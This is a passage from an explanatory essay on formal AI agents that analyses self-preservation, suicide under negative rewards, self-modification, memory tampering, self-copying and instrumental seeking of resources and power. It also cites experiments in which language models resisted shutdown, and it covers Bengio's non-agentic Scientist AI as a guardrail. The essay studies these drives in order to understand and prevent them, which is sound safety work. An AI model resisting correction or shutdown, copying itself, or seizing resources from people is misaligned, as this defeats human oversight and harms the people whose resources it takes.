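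A knowledge-seeker is harder to fool. If an environment could always predict the agent's actions, the agent would never try some actions and never discover some differences between environments, which contradicts the proof that it eventually learns. Orseau and Ring therefore argue that an environment can forge the agent's memory only finitely many times without being detected. They assume that the agent has a reliable clock, and they admit they haven't ruled out an environment that transforms a genuine record without predicting anything. Their argument also relies on the convergence proof for deterministic worlds.

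These are good reasons to think that a knowledge-seeker would keep observing the real world, but they don't make it a good basis for a general intelligence that people can direct. If its designers later wanted to give it a useful task, they would have to change its code, which the knowledge-seeker has a reason to prevent. Everitt and colleagues note the same problem for every realistic agent, which will resist correction if its first utility function is wrong.

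Hibbard suggests using knowledge-seeking only for a training period. This could avoid the conflict if the designers wrote the later goal into the utility function from the start. But they would then have to specify that goal before the agent had learned anything, so knowledge-seeking would no longer be a substitute for choosing the right goal.

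## When an agent accepts or avoids its own death

Unlike the survival agent, an agent that seeks reward or knowledge protects itself only if it expects to gain by doing so. Whether it protects itself can depend on seemingly minor technical choices, such as where zero lies on its utility scale and what value the formula assigns to a future without the agent.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code, but only the agent can change it. In their Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent very high utility for turning itself into a simpleton that can only repeat one action. They examine whether a reward maximizer, a goal-seeker, a prediction-seeker and a knowledge-seeker would change themselves in this way, to their own detriment.

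In *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, AlexMennen answers that any utility maximizer would accept. This is true almost by definition, because the entry describes the reward as larger than anything the agent could get otherwise. The danger is that the offer may be false, and an agent that has become a simpleton can't do anything about it if the reward never comes.

An agent's utility function determines what kind of offer it will accept and how large the offer must be. Suppose a reward maximizer has a horizon of ten steps and expects a reward of 0.6 per step if it stays as it is. It accepts a reliable offer of 1 per step because its total reward would be 10 instead of 6. If a false offer would give it no reward, it accepts whenever it is more than 60% sure that the offer is real.

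The prediction-seeker would accept an endless string of zeros because its utility function would count each zero as a correct prediction. The goal-seeker would accept if the environment promised to produce the goal sooner or more reliably than the agent could. The survival agent would refuse every offer because the change itself would reduce its utility to 0.

Zeros can't tempt a knowledge-seeking agent to become a simpleton, but real information can. For example, the environment could offer to read a library aloud to the agent afterwards. The agent accepts if the books would rule out more environments than it could rule out by exploring, because its utility function scores the history of observations whether or not the agent can still use them. So a goal that resists the delusion box can still lead an agent to give up its intelligence.

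### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point at which observations stop. By this definition a simpleton is not dead, because it still receives observations. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so it can't act again once observations stop.

AIXI's equations allow for the agent's death because programs that stop printing make the universal prior's probabilities sum to less than 1. If a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to one observation, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest, the total is 0.8. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as a 20% chance of death.

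"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for a reward-maximizing agent, a shortfall in the total probability of its next percepts has the same effect as a "death state" that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore needs no explicit concept of death to plan around it. The 0 comes from the value formula, which adds nothing for steps that don't happen, and not from a decision about how to value death. Whether 0 is a good or bad outcome depends on the other rewards.

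Suppose an agent has three steps left and expects rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for working. At any step it can instead press a switch that ends all observations, and then it gets no reward for that step or any later one. The table gives its total reward for each plan with these rewards, with every reward lowered by 1, and with an explicit death state whose reward is also lowered by 1.

| Agent presses the switch | Original rewards | Rewards lowered by 1 | Rewards and death state lowered by 1 |
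|---|---|---|---|
| At step 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| At step 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| At step 3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Never | 1.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

With the original rewards, the agent never presses the switch. Lowering them by 1 reverses the ranking of the plans, so the agent presses the switch immediately. Adding the death state restores the original ranking, because every plan then loses 3.

Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does.

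The theorems don't cover scales that contain both positive and negative rewards, where the agent's choice depends on the rewards it expects. If we lower each reward in the example by 0.5, working through all three steps is worth 0.2 and the agent lives. If we lower each by 0.6, the same work is worth −0.1 and the agent presses the switch at once.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Its designers would not have to specify a forbidden action and then stop the agent from getting around the rule. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that it is hard to design a relatively safe way for it to die. Their definition of death requires only that observations stop, so the agent has no reason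 to choose a method that spares its surroundings. The safeguard would also stop working if someone added a death state with a low enough reward, perhaps while fixing what looked like a bug.

### Growing confidence in survival

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of death, and Martin and colleagues show that surviving biases this estimate. They compare a risky environment with a safe copy that redistributes the probability of death among the possible observations. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, it shifts belief from the risky environment to the safe copy.

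Suppose the risk of dying in the risky environment is 10% per step and the agent initially considers the two environments equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the risky environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, the odds are about 1 to 100, and the agent estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 0.1%, although the chance is still 10% if it is in the risky environment.

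Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. It means that an agent in the risky environment can't find out that it is there. The agent's reasoning about probability is still correct. It has only a 1% chance of surviving 44 steps in the risky environment, so if its initial beliefs were reasonable, most agents that survive this long are in the safe one.

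Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk. In a world with a constant 10% risk, almost no agent would live long enough for this limit to matter, but the estimate starts to fall at the first step.

The result does not extend to actions the agent avoids. If jumping off a cliff is certain death and everything else is safe, AIXI with positive rewards never jumps. It is equally likely to survive its other actions whether or not the cliff is deadly, so surviving them doesn't weaken its belief that jumping would kill it. An agent becomes confident that an action is safe by taking it and surviving. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries more unfamiliar actions than AIXI, could therefore become confident that many more of them are safe.

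### How knowledge-seekers value death

Martin and colleagues consider only rewards, but we can work out from the definitions what their reading of the shortfall implies for knowledge-seeking agents. Suppose the room with three switches also contains an off switch that would certainly end all observations, and the agent's horizon is three steps away.

| Utility function | Looking at all three switches | Pressing the off switch first |
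|---|---|---|
| Square agent, −ρ(h) | −1/8 | 0 |
| Square agent rewritten, 1 − ρ(h) | 7/8 | 0 |
| Shannon agent, −log₂ ρ(h) | 3 bits | 0 |
| KL-KSA, information gain | 3 bits | 0 |

The Square agent's utility is the negative of a probability, so it can never be positive. The agent therefore prefers death, which has a utility of zero, to any amount of knowledge. Learning more shrinks the difference, and an agent with 20 bits of knowledge has a utility of about minus one millionth. But a maximizer acts on even tiny differences.

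Everitt and colleagues write the same agent's utility as 1 − ρ(h), to fit a framework in which utility lies between 0 and 1. Probabilities in their framework add up to 1, so the added constant doesn't affect the agent's choices. Where probabilities can add up to less than 1, the constant turns a suicidal agent into one that preserves itself. Ring and Orseau also state that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but their −ρ(h) falls outside that range.

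This is consistent with their claim that the knowledge-seeker guards its code. In their model of mortality, when a simpleton replaces the agent, observations keep arriving and the original utility function still scores them. If the simpleton learns nothing, ρ(h) stops falling and the utility stays the same, so replacement is worse than continued exploration. The Square agent would resist being replaced, even though it would welcome the end of all observations.

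The Shannon agent's utility is never negative, so it has no reason to seek death. KL-KSA might have one, depending on whether we measure its information gain by entropy or by divergence, because the two no longer have the same average when the probabilities sum to less than one.

For example, suppose KL-KSA is 90% sure that a door kills eight of every nine agents that go through it, and 10% sure that the door is harmless. It has a 20% chance of coming through alive, and if it does, it will consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Its beliefs then change just as they did after the unexpected tails in the coin example, a gain of −0.53 bits measured by entropy and 0.74 bits measured by divergence. Multiplied by the 20% chance of survival, these become:

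expected gain measured by entropy = 0.2 × (−0.53) = −0.11 bits

expected gain measured by divergence = 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.15 bits

If the agent looks only one step ahead and measures entropy, it prefers certain death, which is worth 0, to trying the door. If it measures divergence instead, it tries the door. Divergence can't be negative, so this version never prefers death to life, but it is indifferent between them once it has nothing left to learn.

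Adding a death state with a reward of 0 made no difference to the reward-maximizing agent, but it changes the result again if a knowledge-seeking agent scores its own death as an observation. The agent would then learn from dying that the door was deadly, and the expected gain from trying the door would rise to 0.27 bits by either measure. Designers who want KL-KSA to treat death as a loss have to prevent it from scoring death as an observation.

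### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be interpreted as death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, and AIXI can't exclude such programs in advance because no algorithm can identify them all.

Wyeth and Hutter therefore propose treating the shortfall as complete ignorance about what comes next. If a hypothesis gives the possible observations a total probability of 0.8, the remaining 0.2 could belong to any continuation of the history. The agent then has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. They evaluate a plan with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it gives the plan's expected utility under the worst distribution in the set,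 which assigns all the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This has the same value as death, so the ignorance reading gives AIXI's usual value function. On other reward scales, the value functions differ. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent no longer gains by ending its observations. Under the ignorance reading, adding a constant to all rewards changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. The two versions of the Square agent also behave identically under this reading.

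Wyeth and Hutter give an example of the harm that the choice of reading can do. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the environment stops and gives no reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Under the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safer of these two plans.

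Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, because the environment has no lower reward. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If the stops are really death, this agent is too optimistic, because it assumes nothing worse than the lowest reward on its scale. The death reading has a different weakness. If we lower both rewards by 1, the safe plan is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent switches to the risky plan even though the danger is the same.

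Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and note that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, but this removes any information about death that the shortfall might contain. Their general framework also lets designers keep interpreting the shortfall as the probability of death and choose a utility for each history that ends, instead of letting the reward scale determine the value of death.

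One technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that, for a broad class of nonnegative utility functions, a computer can approximate a plan's value from below, with estimates that never decrease. Under the death reading, this generally fails when some rewards are negative.

### When self-modification is harmless

An agent that can rewrite itself may also lose its goal while its program keeps running. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function predicts how a modification would change the agent's later actions and evaluates the results using the agent's current utility function.

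Their chess-playing agent, which can change its utility function to one that always returns 1, illustrates both conditions. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of winning if it keeps its original utility function and a 10% chance if it changes it, because it would then stop trying to win. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing the goal |
|---|---|---|
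| Hedonistic (judges the future by its future goal) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant (assumes its actions won't change) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic (meets both conditions) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent may or may not, and the realistic agent refuses. In the theorem about realistic agents, a change is harmless if the agent's actions afterward are as good, by its original utility function, as the original program's. Everitt and colleagues let the agent modify itself in any way at any time, so the result doesn't depend on limiting its access to its own code. Designers also don't have to punish self-modification, and punishing it might prevent useful changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program.

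The theorem implies that an agent will preserve its goal, but not that it will preserve itself. A realistic agent could replace all its code with a different program that pursues the goal equally well, which the strict survival agent would never do. If the realistic agent's rewards were negative and death counted as 0, deleting itself would be a good action according to its utility function.

The theorem also does not imply that a realistic agent would refuse the Simpleton Gambit. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on how it has modified itself. The gambit breaks this assumption because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the change. A realistic agent offered enough real utility should accept.

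Harmlessness is also relative to the first utility function, which may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent designed to learn its goal may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges later goals by its current one. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. A knowledge-seeker has less reason to do this, because its utility function rewards exploration. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with observations either, such as by making the chess program report a win.

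### Lost memories and extra copies

All these definitions assume that the agent keeps an accurate record of its history. Orseau and Ring show that if the environment can tamper with that record, an agent must sometimes act truly at random to behave optimally, presumably because this keeps the environment from predicting its actions.

The survival agent and the Square agent would rank amnesia and death differently. The survival agent's utility depends only on its code, so erasing its memory does not directly lower that utility, although the agent would have to learn about its dangers again. If the Square agent's utility depends on its stored record, erasing the record after it has looked at all three switches lowers its utility from −1/8 back to −1. If death counts as 0, the Square agent would rank death first, keeping its record second and losing it last.

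For KL-KSA, the result depends on whether forgetting counts as a step. If it does, the entropy of the agent's beliefs rises by 3 bits when it forgets, and looking at the switches again only recovers those 3 bits. If it doesn't, the agent gains another 3 bits each time it forgets and looks again. It could then fake knowledge after all, and would have a reason to erase its own memory.

Copying an agent makes it unclear which program counts as the agent. Ring and Orseau's model has only one agent and one history, so a second copy running elsewhere adds nothing to the survival agent's utility. It also adds nothing to a knowledge-seeking agent's utility, unless what the copy learns reaches the original.

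This simplification disappears in the later model of Orseau and Ring, where the environment itself computes the agent and could in principle compute two copies of it. The survival agent's utility function then has to specify what must last. If one particular copy must last, a backup doesn't help, and the agent will resist being moved to a new machine. If any copy is enough, the agent can accept the destruction of the machine it runs on, but it has a reason to make as many copies as it can. If two copies each face an independent 1% risk of destruction, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000.

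## Whether seeking knowledge or survival leads to seeking resources

An agent that copies itself needs machines to run the copies, and those machines need space and electricity. The agent might seek these resources even though its utility function doesn't mention them. This would be an instrumental drive, a tendency to pursue something because it helps with almost any goal. Even an agent with a seemingly modest goal like knowledge or survival could compete with people for energy and materials if it expected to learn more or last longer that way.

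### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. It would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal.

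*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if the goal is good chess and more resources would improve the chess, the agent should try to get more resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that an agent will prefer to get them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. To predict that a particular agent will take resources, we need five premises:

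1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. More resources would let it do things it can't do now.
3. Some of those things would serve its goal better than anything it can already do.
4. The improvement outweighs the cost and risk of getting the resources.
5. Nothing in the goal counts against taking them.

All of Ring and Orseau's agents choose actions this way. None of their utility functions has a term for people or their property, so taking resources from people does not in itself lower any agent's utility. Whether an agent would take them depends on how much utility it would gain from the resources and how much it would lose in getting them.

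### Two mathematical versions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world divided into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one. Some actions return more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels do once they have collected the energy it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent doesn't care about a region, and resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The agent may still take them if it cares about the region a little. For example, if the region's state can change the agent's utility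 by at most 5 units and the region's resources would add 8 units elsewhere, the agent takes them.

In one example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, then use it to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Suppose each region has 100 bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in region h, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, the agent burns at least 99 of the bits in h.

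Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this model to argue that a powerful AI would not leave people alone just because space contains far more energy than the Earth, since it could take both. It would spare the Earth only if stripping the planet took more resources than it yielded, and they note that each square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would also trade with people only as long as trade gained it more than force would.

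*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains a different approach by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who count the reward functions that favor each option. In one example, an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If the three states have different rewards and the agent cares mainly about the distant future, it wants to end up in the best one. Shutdown ranks first in only a third of the possible orderings, so most reward functions favor staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

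Neither model fits a knowledge-seeker. Its utility depends on its history of observations instead of the final state of the world, and it may learn something the first time it visits a state but nothing the second time. Counting reward functions is also most useful when we don't know what an agent wants. We have the exact utility functions for the knowledge-seeker and the survival agent, so we can calculate what resources are worth to them.

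### What a knowledge-seeker could do with more

In the formal model, an agent has no use for faster computers because its equations assume unlimited computation. An outside computer runs the agent's code, even when the environment can rewrite that code. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is separate from its world in the same way. They admit that their model can represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it gets certain resources.

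The agent's set of possible observations is fixed, which limits how much it can learn per step, however many resources it has. It can only use resources to make its observations more informative within that limit, for example by pointing its camera through a telescope instead of at a wall.

An agent built in the real world would have more uses for resources. It could add cameras, and it would need computers to interpret their recordings. The running time of Aslanides's version of KL-KSA grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, so considering ten times as many hypotheses could take a hundred times as much computation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI whose only goal was to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

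### Ten steps with and without the equipment

Suppose a knowledge-seeker has ten steps left and, as in the definition used by Leike and Hutter, only information gained within the horizon counts. With what it has, it can learn 1 bit per step, or 10 bits in total. If it instead spends two steps seizing someone's equipment, learning nothing, and then learns 3 bits per step for the other eight, it learns 24 bits.

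If there is plenty left to learn, the agent gains 24 bits by seizing the equipment and 10 by leaving it alone. It would seize the equipment even at a 58% risk of being destroyed in the attempt, because 42% of 24 is slightly more than 10.

If only 8 bits are left to learn, the agent learns all 8 with or without the equipment. It has no reason to prefer the equipment, and even a tiny risk is enough to deter it. Extra resources increase the total only if there is more to learn than the agent could learn without them before its horizon.

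A longer horizon can therefore weaken the agent's drive to acquire the equipment. If the agent has 24 bits left to learn, the equipment lets it learn 14 extra bits over ten steps but none over 24 steps, because in that time it can learn everything unaided. If there is no limit on what it can learn, a longer horizon makes the equipment more valuable, adding 24 bits over ten steps and 66 bits over 24 steps.

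Discounting complicates this. The table gives each plan's value in bits over ten steps, when each step counts less than the one before by the percentage shown.

| Discount per step | Plenty to learn, no seizure | Plenty to learn, seizure | 8 bits left, no seizure | 8 bits left, seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

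With 8 bits left to learn, a small discount breaks the tie in favor of seizing the equipment. An agent that seizes it learns nothing for two steps, then 3, 3 and 2 bits, so it finishes at step 5 instead of step 8. A very impatient agent leaves the equipment alone because it discounts later learning too heavily to accept the two-step delay. Agents switch to leaving it alone at a discount of about 25% per step when 8 bits are left, and about 42% when there is plenty to learn.

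A risk of interruption has the same effect as discounting. If there is a 10% chance at each step that someone permanently stops the agent, later information is worth less to it by exactly the amounts in the second row. A mild threat of shutdown could therefore make a nearly satisfied knowledge-seeker hurry and take equipment it would otherwise have ignored.

### How much there is to learn

The agent doesn't know how many bits the world will yield. The entropy of its beliefs limits its expected gain, and under the universal prior that entropy is infinite. But the information may be hard to collect. In the maze experiments, KL-KSA could keep refining its estimate of how often a tile gives a reward, but each doubling of the number of visits added only about half a bit. Equipment that tripled the number of visits would add about 0.8 bits, whether the increase was from a hundred visits to three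 hundred or from a million to three million.

A knowledge-seeker gains little from machines that repeat the same measurement faster, and much more from instruments that let it investigate something new. Those instruments tend to be large and expensive. It would soon have no use for them in a small, simple world, but in a world like ours it would have something new to investigate for a very long time.

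This complicates the case for knowledge-seeking. The arguments that the agent will avoid the delusion box and traps work best in a complex world, where there is always more to learn. The agent also has the strongest and longest-lasting reason to take resources in such a world.

### The survival agent never has enough

The survival agent gets utility from every step at which its code is intact, so it never finishes achieving its goal. Suppose it faces a 1% risk of losing its code at each step and could use resources to cut the risk to 0.1%, perhaps by building a shield. Doing so would raise its chance of lasting 100 steps from about 37% to about 90%.

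The agent's utility is the number of steps it survives. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the shield raises the expected number from about 63 to about 95, so the agent would accept up to a 34% risk of immediate destruction to get it. A second shield that cut the risk at each step to 0.01% would add only about four more steps, so the agent would accept at most about a 4% risk for it.

The drive fades here only because the horizon is short. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the second shield raises the expected number of steps from about 1,000 to about 6,300, and the agent would accept an 84% chance of immediate destruction to get it. However safe the agent already is, a long enough horizon makes further safety valuable. By contrast, the knowledge-seeker with a fixed amount left to learn becomes less interested in equipment when it has more time.

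Discounting restrains the survival agent much as a short horizon does. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the agent would accept only about an 8% risk to get the first shield.

These figures rest on the assumption that resources make the agent safer, which may be false. Seizing a power station attracts attention, and an agent that can hide may be better off owning nothing. In Ring and Orseau's model, the survival agent doesn't need electricity, because the computer running it is outside the environment and never stops. Orseau and Ring's later model is more realistic. In it, the environment carries out the agent's computations, so the agent depends on the matter it is made of and has a reason to keep a supply of it.

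Under some conditions, such as when a delusion box needs a new program at every step, the reward maximizer behaves like the survival agent and has the same reasons to gather resources. The prediction-seeker has similar reasons, since it loses its perfect prediction record if something replaces its code. The goal-seeker needs resources only until it succeeds or fakes success, and it has little reason to spend time gathering them because it discounts the future steeply.

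### Power as a goal in itself

These calculations treat resources as a means to an end. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that universal agents also seek power for its own sake. They measure power by empowerment, an agent's control over what happens next.

They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They show that a quantity they call variational empowerment can be written as:

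variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)

Here π* is the optimal policy, which always picks the best action, and ζ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behavior. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that an agent that learns to act optimally also maximizes its empowerment, so it will seek power even where power brings no extra reward.

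The inference fails because variational empowerment is an estimate that never exceeds the true empowerment. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the true value, but the true value need not have risen. Suppose a hall has four doors and gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while a sealed cell offers no choices and gives 1. In the hall, the agent's actions can lead to four different results, so its empowerment is 2 bits, compared with 0 in the cell. AIXI enters the cell and stays. Self-AIXI learns to do the same, the divergence falls to zero, and variational empowerment reaches its maximum for the cell, which is 0 bits.

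The derivation has two further problems. Empowerment is defined by the way of choosing actions that conveys the most information, but Hayashi and Takahashi later substitute the reward-maximizing policy. An agent that always takes the same best action conveys no information by taking it. They also add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, meant to push it toward the optimal policy, but with the positive coefficient they specify, the term penalizes the actions that the optimal policy favors. Their appendix gives the coefficient as positive in one place and negative in another.

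Their main example has an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it can do many things and one where it can do few. They suggest that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more options. But AIXI counts reward over its whole horizon, so it prefers the extra options if they might lead to more reward later, which is the ordinary instrumental drive. Nothing in AIXI's formula makes it prefer options that never lead to more reward.

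Hayashi and Takahashi extend their warning to an AI scientist that seeks truth purely out of curiosity, which would include KL-KSA. But curiosity and empowerment are different quantities. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines knowledge-seeking as maximizing the information that future observations give about the environment, and equates this with KL-KSA's goal. Empowerment measures the information that the agent's actions give about its observations. For example, an agent gets 2 bits of empowerment but learns nothing from a panel of four buttons whose effects it already knows, while it can learn a lot from a distant star that it cannot control.

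If designers added an explicit bonus for empowerment to an agent's utility, the agent would seek control for its own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi haven't shown that AIXI or KL-KSA already contains such a bonus.

### Which kind of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds that the instrumental argument has some truth but is limited. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose the first.

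Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a living agent can typically do nothing and get the same outcome as if it were dead. Free information also counts, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because the claim that they help with every goal is an idealization.

This argument is limited because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each. Tarsney proves that we can't say in general which of two such powers an agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals.

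| Agent's goal | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The survival agent resembles the agent in the first row if only one of the four outcomes destroys its code. It wants to be able to prevent that outcome and doesn't care which of the others happens. The goal-seeker resembles the agent in the second row if only one outcome achieves its goal. Both seek power, but knowing that wouldn't be enough to predict what they would do.

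Tarsney adds that this matters less for an agent with a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent would want that power, unless it is already doing very well or would lose too much by trying. The knowledge-seeker is a partial exception, because it wants the power to look and to test things but not to decide in advance what it will find. If it set all three switches itself, it would learn nothing by looking at them afterward, just as it learns nothing from a delusion box it has programmed.

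Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Knowledge is similarly easy to share, since two agents can read the same measurement. But they can't point one telescope in two directions at once, and the energy that runs one computer can't also run another.

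### Whether the drive would be catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the fear of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. For example, money would help Thorstad, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

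This is a good objection to general claims about AI systems, but it doesn't apply to the agents discussed here. A knowledge-seeker has only one goal, so it lacks the competing goals that restrain a person. Even if it learned to predict perfectly which actions people would call theft, that would give it no reason to avoid them. Thorstad likewise distinguishes understanding morality from acting on it.

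To support the view that capable systems would not misread their goals so badly, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when it acts on its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which some leading models resisted shutdown when their tasks were incomplete.

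In response to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Thorstad objects that designers decide how much the agent cares about each region and could give a high value to the one where people live. That would work in their model, though an agent that values a region may still rearrange it. For a knowledge-seeker, it would mean adding a second goal that somebody would have to specify correctly, which knowledge-seeking was supposed to make unnecessary.

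Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions is stronger. Suppose that instead of a single shutdown state, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a network of 98 states in which it harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. Its only alternative is a room with two states. If every ordering of the 100 rewards is equally likely, the best state has a 98% chance of being in Dreamland. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown therefore predicts that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, but this reply appeals to what the agent values instead of the number of states.

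KL-KSA would stay out of Dreamland because it would learn nothing from counting sheep there. The survival agent would enter if its code were safer inside, and a designer could use this to keep it harmless. Once inside, it would have no reason to take resources from people, except to protect Dreamland itself.

Thorstad is also right that the size of the drive to acquire resources matters as much as whether it exists. An agent that takes only one telescope wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The calculations suggest that a knowledge-seeker would stop at some point if it could learn only a limited amount, but we can't tell from them how much of the world it would have taken by then.

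### A scientist that does not act

Each of these drives requires an agent that chooses its actions for their consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system that does not choose actions this way. The system, called Scientist AI, consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It keeps something like AIXI's mixture but drops the step that selects the action with the highest value.

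Its designers expect it to answer questions about what is true, what explains an observation, and what would happen if someone took a certain action. People could ask it how likely a drug is to work or why it favors one theory over another. They could also use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

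Scientist AI could also help design experiments. With the three coins that distinguished KL-KSA from the earlier agents, it could calculate how much information to expect from tossing each one. KL-KSA would make the same calculation and then toss the most informative coin, whereas Scientist AI would only report the numbers and let someone else toss it. Scientist AI could also report that seizing the equipment would yield 24 bits instead of 10, without having any reason to seize it.

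A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world through them. For example, its prediction that a candidate will win an election may come true because it changed some voters' minds. The prediction-seeker would gain from this, since it gets utility whenever it is right. One proposal for preventing this influence in Scientist AI is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

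Bengio and Richardson's follow-up paper also specifies how to train such a system, called a "disinterested" predictor. Training must never use the effects of the system's answers to adjust the system or select its successors. A predictor would then gain no training advantage by steering the world toward easily predicted outcomes. Bengio and colleagues describe their arguments for the design's accuracy and safety as semi-formal. They consider it highly unlikely, but not impossible, that a system trained this way would develop preferences.

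The design is safe only if people don't turn the system into an agent. A short program could ask the system which of a thousand possible actions would be most informative, carry out that action, add the result to the data and ask again. Together they would be a knowledge-seeking agent, with the same reason to seize the equipment. Bengio and colleagues therefore want any code that acts on the predictions to be open to inspection, and they want the predictor to check each action before the code carries it out. People would still have to define harm, so this system, unlike Orseau's agent, would need human guidance.

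## Experiments that destroy the agent or its surroundings

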